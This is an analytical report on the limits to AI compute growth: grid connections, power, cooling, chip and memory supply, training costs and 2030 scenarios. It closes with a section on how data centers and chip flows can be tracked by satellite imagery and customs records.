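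Smith and colleagues project that data center electricity demand will grow by 457 terawatt-hours in the United States alone, almost as much as the IEA projects for the whole world from 2025 to 2030. Both can be right only if demand barely grows elsewhere. The projections probably differ because the American one leaves out limits on grid power, so it includes servers that companies may want but be unable to plug in.

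### Waiting for a connection

Before a grid operator connects a large data center or power plant, it simulates how the project would change the flow of power at peak demand and works out which lines and transformers need upgrades. The developer sees the estimated cost and decides whether to go ahead. If the developer drops out, the operator may have to redo its studies of later projects that relied on those upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes a wind farm whose share of the upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started running.

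US grid operators mostly handle connection requests in the order they arrive and charge little for a place in the queue, so a developer with a $38 billion project can wait behind one with no customers. This is the main reason electricity can determine how fast AI companies build, even though it is such a small part of their budget. If operators auctioned connections, AI companies could outbid almost anyone.

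Because a place in the grid connection queue costs little, developers also file speculative requests and several requests for the same project. In October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand is 85.9 gigawatts. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centers larger than 100 megawatts and that half of those will reach their planned capacity, so only about a quarter of the planned power will be used. A quarter of the Texas queue would still be about 36 gigawatts, or 42% of the grid's record demand.

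Equipment is also slow to arrive. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the IEA's 2026 report, gives the waiting times for transformers and gas turbines, and Works in Progress gives those for connecting power plants. The building time comes from Epoch AI (2025).

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Build a gigawatt data center | Two years or less at the fastest sites |
| Get a transformer | Two to three years |
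| Agree on a power plant's grid connection | 34 months (median, 2023) |
| Connect a power plant to the grid | 55 months (median, 2023), up from less than 20 in 2005 |
| Get a gas turbine | Five years |

The comparison somewhat overstates the delay, because Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing becomes visible, and a developer can apply for power and order turbines long before that. But a developer who orders five years ahead has to guess how much computing customers will want and which chips will provide it. If efficiency keeps improving 40% a year, chips will do more than five times as many operations per joule by the time the turbines arrive.

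The IEA analyzed where companies plan to build data centers and found that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

### The heat problem moves from chips to buildings

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Chip designers responded to the end of Dennard scaling by limiting the heat from each square millimeter, but AI companies have increased the heat from each server rack by packing chips tightly and running them near full power. The IEA found that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and expects another fourfold increase by 2027. A rack the size of a refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

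Air can't carry away the heat from a dense rack of GPUs at a reasonable speed. A rack with 72 GPUs that use 1,000 watts each gives off about 110 kilowatts, including the heat from the other server equipment. A cubic meter of air that warms by 15°C absorbs about 18 kilojoules, so fans would have to push six cubic meters through the rack every second. If the front of the rack measures 1.2 square meters, the air would have to move at 5 meters a second. A rack with four times the power would need a gale of 20 meters a second. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so less than two liters a second would cool the 110-kilowatt rack.

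Modern AI data centers use liquid cooling. A coolant flows through metal plates in the racks, absorbs the chips' heat, and passes it to a separate stream of water that releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). This lets developers pack chips more tightly, but the chips still need the same power. Once a site with a fixed grid connection uses all its available power, it can do more computing only by becoming more efficient, much like a processor with a fixed power limit.

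AI data centers also change their power draw abruptly. According to the IEA, server load repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Synchronized training is a likely cause, because thousands of chips calculate and then wait for data at the same time. Batteries can smooth these swings, and the IEA estimates that data centers could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

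### Getting power sooner

Some developers generate their own electricity. When xAI opened the first Colossus in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. According to Ostrovsky, xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days this way. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods.

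Few developers can copy this quickly. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so a company that doesn't already have turbines faces the five-year wait. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of capacity for a one-gigawatt load. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) counts 47 gigawatts of planned on-site gas power for US data centers, but developers have started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Even 27 gigawatts would cover only about one more year of AI growth at the current rate.

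Data centers could free much more grid capacity by using less power when demand peaks. Grid companies build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centers cut 0.25% of their annual consumption by partly shutting down during those hours. The cut equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, or 88 hours at three-quarters power. For a one-gigawatt site that costs $8.5 billion a year, 0.25% of the cost is about $21 million, far less than the cost of opening a month late.

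Despite the apparent benefits of flexibility, several obstacles keep data centers from adopting it. A training run can pause and resume from a saved copy, but customers expect answers even during a heat wave. Ostrovsky says the technical problems are significant and solutions are at an early stage. A developer also gains little from being flexible unless the grid operator connects it sooner in return. Texas already lets power plants connect before upgrades are complete if they agree to switch off when lines are full, and the IEA recommends similar deals for data centers. A national total of 76 gigawatts also wouldn't help a site whose local line is full all year.

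A company can also spread its computing over several sites. This is easy for inference, and low-communication methods make it possible for training. According to Ostrovsky, frontier training could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest US power plant can generate only about 7. Using several sites lets a company draw on spare capacity in several local grids, but it doesn't reduce the total electricity the company needs. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they train models across many sites.

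### Can the United States expand its power supply in time?

Ostrovsky thinks the US can probably build enough power for AI. Electricity generation there has barely grown in decades because demand barely grew, and prices stayed roughly flat after inflation, so the slow growth isn't evidence that the country has lost the ability to build. Companies that can afford the chips can also afford gas turbines, solar panels and batteries. He calculates that, on current trends, US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. The country has expanded its electricity supply quickly before. The projections from Smith and colleagues imply that total US electricity use will grow about 5% a year from 2024 to 2030, a pace last seen between the 1950s and the 1970s, when households were buying air conditioners and washing machines.

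Others doubt that the industry can return to that pace soon enough. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the most binding constraint on US computing capacity. Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Goldman Sachs that the grid could severely restrict the AI industry's growth. It contrasted this with China, where an analyst who toured its AI hubs found that people took energy for granted. In 2026, the research firm Gartner suggested that access to power could become the main limit by 2030 (reported in Amir 2026, *Could data center growth halt by 2030?*). *Out of Thin Air* argues that shortages of turbines, transformers and transmission lines are unlikely to end fully within a few years, even if the government removes regulatory obstacles, and proposes flexible demand as the faster remedy.

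Grid operators' figures support some of the concern about electricity shortages. In 2025, PJM, which runs the largest US grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand, and the Texas operator forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. These forecasts may include data centers that nobody will build, but operators have to plan before they know which projects will go ahead.

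The two sides partly answer different questions. Ostrovsky argues mainly, and convincingly, that the country can produce enough electricity, while the pessimists' best evidence is about how long it takes to deliver that electricity to a particular site. So far the best-funded developers have found ways around the delays, and the record for a single site has grown fivefold since August 2024. Smaller companies may not be able to do the same, because they can't all buy their own turbines. The IEA also expects high-bandwidth memory to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, so some finished sites could have power but no chips. Electricity constraints will probably delay many projects and raise their costs while total US capacity keeps growing.

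### Local opposition and moratoria

A developer with power and chips still needs permission to build. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. In July 2026, Data Center Frontier's *The AI Infrastructure Split Screen* described increasingly organized resistance to data centers over power, water, land use and who benefits.

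The evidence is mixed on the common complaint that data centers raise electricity bills. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices, probably because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. But in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale prices rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers.

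Some opponents want moratoria, which temporarily stop officials from approving new data centers. Plaintiffs have challenged such moratoria as unconstitutional. A company can still build elsewhere, but if it moves to a different grid, it has to apply for a new connection and may lose years it has already spent waiting for one.

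## How long can compute keep growing this fast?

Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth came from longer training runs, which will probably stop getting longer around 2027. Bigger budgets and more chips can sustain growth for some years after that, but on current trends a single run would cost $1 trillion in 2031.

### Run length

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. An early start gives more months of computing, but on older chips and with older methods. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and that better algorithms do the same job with a third of the compute each year. If a run lasts d years and has to end on a fixed date, the useful work it does is proportional to

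d / (3 × 1.35)ᵈ

This is highest when

d = 1 / ln(3 × 1.35) = 0.715 years

or 8.6 months. Better chips alone would justify runs of more than two years, so the limit comes mostly from better algorithms.

| Length of run | Useful work, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A six-month run does 94% of the useful work with 70% of the chip time, so many developers may stop well short of the maximum. Epoch AI puts the best length at 6.1 to 14.2 months. The calculation assumes that a developer with a growing budget can add new chips in the middle of a run. If it could not, and its budget grew 3.5-fold a year, the best length would fall to about 4.5 months.

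In Epoch AI's sample of 38 frontier language models, the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A run in December 2026 would last about 7.5 months, and runs could then grow only 15% longer before reaching the limit.

Without longer runs, fivefold growth would become

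5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6 times a year

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, gets almost the same rate from hardware alone. It compares the about 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 faster ones planned for a Texas data center in 2026, and finds that the speed of frontier training systems grew by a factor of 3.55 a year. Developers could still keep training compute growing fivefold a year, but they would have to expand their clusters that much faster.

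### Spending

Training costs grow 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the time it takes for a $1 billion run to become a $1 trillion run is

ln 1,000 / ln 3.5 = 5.5 years

Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025, so on this trend the cost of the largest run would have passed $1 billion in early 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the whole industry's capex on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, which is almost 1% of world GDP and 3% of US GDP. If the trend continued, one training run in 2031 would cost as much as the industry now invests in a year.

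Buying the chips would cost several times more than the run itself, as it did for GPT-4. Chips lose about a quarter of their value in nine months, so a $1 trillion run would need roughly $4 trillion worth of chips. Less than three years after that, a run would cost as much as the US economy now produces in a year.

Industry capex grows more slowly than training costs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capex at the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and has recently grown about 70% a year. Even that rate can't last long, because if AI capex starts at 1% of world output and grows 70% a year while the world economy grows 3%, it reaches 10% of output in 4.6 years.

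Faster economic growth would prolong the growth in compute only a little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that AI might raise economic growth to between 10 and 20% a year, but not to 300%, so the size of the economy eventually caps compute. If the economy grew 20% a year, AI capex would reach a tenth of world output after 6.6 years, two years later than with ordinary growth.

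Amodei also guessed that companies would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that the amount would roughly triple each year after that, which comes to around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the data centers built that year would cost about $11 trillion, or a tenth of current world output. They could also use more than half as much electricity as the United States generated in 2023, when its power plants produced 477 gigawatts on average. The forecast is plausible for the early years, but building that much in 2029 would require a very different economy.

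### Chip supply

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Google's TPUs show no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

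Suppose that one developer uses 5% of the world's AI capacity for training and that its runs no longer get longer. If its training compute grows fivefold a year while world capacity grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles every year, to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. It would need all the world's AI chips after

ln 20 / ln 2 = 4.3 years

Five percent is a reasonable figure for a leading developer if it includes experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving customers together.

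A single training run needs only a small fraction of the world's AI compute. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 takes about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. About 320,000 H100-equivalents could do that in 7.5 months at 40% of their 8-bit peak, and manufacturers have sold roughly 50 million H100-equivalents. A developer willing to cut back on experiments could therefore keep enlarging its biggest run for several years after its total compute slowed down. This would slow its later progress, because developers find better methods through experiments.

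Once the leading developers have taken over most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total compute. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require capex to more than double every year. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, capex would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030.

### Packaging, memory and fabrication

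Manufacturers can't raise output 2.5-fold just because customers have the money. A leading accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, logic chips to do the arithmetic, and advanced packaging, which connects the two through a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI describes how shortages have moved from one of these to another.

From late 2024 to early 2025, packaging was the tightest constraint. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all the packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Computing power can grow faster than this because newer chips provide more of it per wafer.

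Memory became the bottleneck in 2025. The same four companies bought almost the whole supply in the second half of the year. Part of their increase was a one-time gain from memory that would otherwise have gone to China, a major buyer until US export controls closed that market. By May 2026, all three major suppliers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch AI and the IEA both expect the shortage to continue through 2027.

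Logic silicon has been easier to get because the four companies used only about 12% of the world's advanced supply in 2025. They could outbid phone and PC makers, who bought much of the rest. AI chips could use about eight times as much even if total production stayed flat. If their use grew 70% a year, they would take up the entire supply in four years.

TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on adding capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and customers were still asking for more. That is only about a twentieth of AI capex, and it also pays for capacity to make other kinds of chips. TSMC has good reason to be more careful than its customers, because it would be left with idle factories if AI demand fell.

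### Lead times

New chip factories and the largest data centers take years to build. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that these long build times would slow compute growth even if investors had plenty of money. Lead time here means the time from planning a project to deploying the AI model it produces.

| What a developer mainly has to wait for | Investment in compute | Lead time |
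|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time. Longer lead times slow growth because investors don't know how profitable a much larger system will be, so they prefer to fund a moderate expansion and see the results before funding the next one. If they let a company triple its compute after each successful project, compute grows by a factor of 3 a year when projects take one year, 1.7 when they take two, and 1.3 when they take four.

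OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and Epoch AI estimated that this was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI pushed the date to about 2035 to allow for longer lead times. It acknowledged that the delay could be shorter, since each tenfold increase might add as little as four months of lead time. Developers might also shorten lead times by finding ways to predict a model's economic value before they deploy it, or by getting permits before they have funding.

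Anthropic, Amodei's company, faces the same problem. New data centers take a year or two to build or reserve. The company's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing tenfold a year, and would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027 if that growth continued. But if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of compute on that basis and revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would have only $250 billion to pay for it. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would leave the company bankrupt. He chose to buy less compute and accept that Anthropic might not be able to serve all its customers.

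His caution helps explain why Anthropic had to buy expensive compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, because its revenue came close to the optimistic forecast. If revenue grew at the third quarter's rate for another quarter, it would reach $100 billion a year, ten times its level at the start of 2026.

The slowdown that the lead-time argument predicted has not happened so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing three- to fourfold a year, and outside lenders are paying for much of the construction. Some projects have also moved faster than expected. In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that Meta's Hyperion data center would be ready in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different stages of the project.

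Strong demand makes it easier to commit to new data centers early. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI-generated text, measured in tokens, grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure relies on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, but the gap is so wide that a new data center will probably have customers. If demand fell, investors would want to see returns on existing data centers before paying for more, and the lead-time argument would become much stronger.

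### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios below all begin at the end of 2026 with a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that costs about $3 billion. Both figures extend estimates for Grok 4 along current trends, because little is known about the compute behind the newest models. *Slowdown After 2028* independently estimates that the Texas site could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, which is close to the compute figure used here.

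The scenarios differ only in spending. In all of them, price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49 a year. "Halves" means that spending takes twice as long to grow by any given factor, so its annual growth factor falls from 3.5 to √3.5, or 1.87. The power estimates assume a nine-month run at 40% of peak 8-bit speed, on hardware that starts out as efficient as Colossus 2 and becomes 40% more efficient each year.

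| | Present trends hold | Spending growth halves | Spending stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in spending per run | ×3.5 | ×1.87 | ×1 |
| Annual growth in training compute | ×5.2 | ×2.8 | ×1.49 |
| Cost of the largest run, end of 2030 | $450 billion | $37 billion | $3 billion |
| Training compute, end of 2030 | 3.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Multiple of Grok 4's compute | 7,400 | 600 | 50 |
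| IT power during the run | 42 GW | 3.4 GW | 0.3 GW |

If present trends hold, the largest training run in 2030 will use more power than all the world's AI data centers had at the end of 2025, and perhaps $1.7 trillion of chips. At around that size, moving data between chips also starts to waste much of the hardware. Such a run is physically possible, but a company would have to order most of the equipment by about 2028, when it could hardly know whether AI revenue would justify the purchase.

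Halved spending growth is much easier to achieve. A $37 billion run is large for one company but small compared with industry capex, which is already near $1 trillion a year. The run would need about one and a half times the power planned for Microsoft's Wisconsin site in 2028, and a developer could spread it over several sites. Power delays might postpone the run by a year or two but probably wouldn't prevent it. This scenario is the most likely of the three by the end of the decade, although the slowdown may not begin until 2028.

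The OECD also considers a stall plausible. In its scenarios for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI capabilities could level off by 2030 if developers can't get enough computing resources or investment drops sharply. Training compute would still grow after spending stopped growing, because the same budget buys better chips every year.

The world's total stock of compute would grow even more. If yearly spending on chips stays constant, the number of years' worth of purchases (at the 2026 rate) that buyers add in four years is

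(1.49⁴ − 1) / ln 1.49 ≈ 9.9

Lu uses this formula for a constant yearly budget with steadily improving efficiency. After 2.5-fold annual growth, the existing stock equals about 1.1 years of purchases at the latest rate. The stock would therefore grow tenfold by the end of 2030 if nobody retired any chips, compared with 39-fold if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. A developer with a frozen budget for new chips could still train a model with considerably more than 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by using more of its old chips.

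### How have earlier forecasts done?

The most detailed forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 | What Epoch AI assumed in 2024 | What has happened since |
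|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | Colossus 2 passed 1.2 GW of IT power in November 2026 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | About 30 GW for US AI data centers by 2030 | AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW at the end of 2025 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents available for one run | Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025 |
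| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | Not directly comparable |
| Delays inside each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP | Chips and networks similar to those of 2024 | Faster connections within racks |

The forecast's hardware assumptions now look cautious. Epoch AI assumed that US data center capacity would grow about 15% a year and that chips would become 28% more energy efficient each year, but efficiency has recently improved by about 40% a year. To go from 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, a developer would have to increase its compute by a factor of only 2.5 each year. World chip capacity is growing at that rate, so the developer wouldn't need a larger share of it. Epoch AI left open whether companies would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and they have since spent that much.

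The consulting firm Bain (2025) projected that AI would need 200 gigawatts by 2030 and $500 billion of capital a year. Companies are already investing about $1 trillion a year. Bain's cost estimate was probably too low, since growing from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 200 five years later would cost about $1.3 trillion a year at $38 billion a gigawatt. Its concern about revenue is more convincing. Bain estimated that cloud companies need about $4 of annual revenue for every $1 of capex, which at the current rate of investment would be about $4 trillion a year, far more than the AI industry earns.

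An older report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued that AI researchers would have to shift from using ever more compute to developing better algorithms and more specialized applications. It cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a success that hadn't needed record amounts of compute. Researchers did find better algorithms, but developers combined them with more compute. Like Ryan Carey's earlier argument about budgets, the report underestimated how much companies would pay once AI products had customers.

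Some newer forecasts place the slowdown around 2028. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's internal spending projections through 2030. If chips keep improving at their past rate, those projections imply that OpenAI's compute will grow at about the historical pace until 2028 and more slowly after that. The projections date from before OpenAI tripled its annual spending, so the exact year is unreliable, but they show that even a developer with very ambitious plans did not expect the old growth rate to last.

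Whitfill and colleagues also estimated how much such a slowdown would delay more capable AI. They measured capability by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and the compute available for experiments limits how fast algorithms improve. If compute grows half as fast, the doubling time therefore becomes 14 months. Under OpenAI's projections, the model predicts that agents that can do month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

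One part of the model was checked on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as a power law, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The model's least certain assumption is that researchers' labor, human or AI, never limits progress in algorithms. If AI systems could find better algorithms without using much more compute for experiments, capabilities could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed.

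## Does reliance on large data centers make AI compute easier to monitor?

Reliance on large data centers makes the largest AI projects easier to monitor. A frontier training run now needs hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents and hundreds of megawatts, and a company that buys that much leaves behind building permits, grid applications, customs records and loan documents. If the growth in compute had come from faster transistors in the same number of machines, it would have left almost none of these records. But outsiders can locate a data center much more easily than they can learn what it computes, and the main laws on frontier AI cover training runs that fit in data centers far smaller than those that satellites track well.

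### Why compute is easier to track than algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument by comparing compute with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Large-scale compute is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. It is excludable, meaning whoever holds the chips can keep other people from using them. A few companies also control the supply. TSMC, for example, depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

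Algorithms have few of these properties. Once researchers publish one, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), by three of the same authors, argues for focusing on compute largely because governing it is feasible.

The end of Dennard scaling strengthens the argument, though less than one might expect. Even if Dennard's 1974 scaling rules still applied, a machine like Colossus would need roughly 80 megawatts. A site that size would still need a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, and its owner would still have to buy the chips. Frontier data centers are conspicuous mostly because developers spend so much on them.

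Sastry and colleagues pointed out that finding a data center doesn't reveal which models it runs. Learning that would require owners to monitor and report how customers use their computers, which raises privacy concerns.

### Measuring a data center from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure data centers, mostly from public evidence. They start with news, company announcements and permits, which may give only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon data center in Indiana.

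A warehouse can look much the same from above, so the researchers look for three features together: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling equipment also gives them an estimate of power, because it has to remove nearly all the heat that the chips produce:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

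The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. At one building in Google's Omaha data center, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and used its model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

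The next step, from power to chips, reverses the earlier calculation of how much power a million H100s need:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

With servers that draw up to 1,275 watts per H100, and the same 14% for other computing equipment, a building with 79 megawatts of IT power could hold

79,000,000 / (1,275 × 1.14) ≈ 54,000 H100s

If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a data center contains, it infers them from what the owner had recently acquired. It then converts the total to H100-equivalents.

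Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* applies this to a whole site. The table shows what each building adds.

| Building | Starts operating | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 304,000 | 3,850 |
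| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The three finished buildings together have 237 megawatts of power capacity and computing power equivalent to 199,000 H100s. At $38 billion a gigawatt, they cost about $9 billion. Epoch AI lists each building at much less than the 210.5 megawatts that the cooling towers on one of them could handle. The estimate from cooling towers seems to be an upper limit here, and the final estimate must also be based on other evidence.

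Satellite images can also give early warning of new capacity at the site. Crews began clearing the land in November 2021, more than two years before the first building opened, and Epoch AI expects a fourth and fifth building because the land for them is already clear. But the fifth should have ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same power. An observer who could see only the cooling towers would miss that difference, so estimating compute depends heavily on knowing which chips Google has.

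### How good are the estimates?

Most of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

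On December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the project a year earlier, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the total. Most of its sites are still in the United States, and it omits many data centers smaller than 100 megawatts.

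The method also works where local records are harder to get. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is based on satellite images, company disclosures and chip data, without the regulatory filings that helped in Omaha.

Some supporters of tracking compute have doubts about satellites. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Sastry, argued later that year with Konstantin Pilz that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* replies that images are still useful for checking what companies say. It found inconsistencies between announcements and images of xAI's Colossus and a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Both positions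 fit the Omaha example, where images date the construction and help estimate power, but the chip count comes mostly from other data.

### Following chips across borders

Chips also leave records when they cross borders. Epoch AI used customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

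Customs records can also reveal concealed shipments, because the exporting and importing countries should both record the same goods. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't prove smuggling by itself, since countries can classify or value the same goods differently.

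Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much compute reached China in violation of US export controls. The first adds up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for allegations that may be false, then raises it to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sells, and gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

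That is about 3% of the world's AI compute, but roughly a third of China's. The range is wide mainly because investigators might have detected anywhere from 10 to 80% of the diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and considers its count almost certainly too low. Customs data therefore show fairly well where most of the world's chips are, but they can miss enough chips to substantially change the estimate of a single country's compute.

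### What are the chips doing?

Arms control inspectors distinguish between completeness and correctness, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies both terms to AI. Completeness means that inspectors know about all the chips that could train a model, and correctness means that owners use those chips as declared. Satellites and customs records help inspectors check completeness but provide almost no evidence about correctness.

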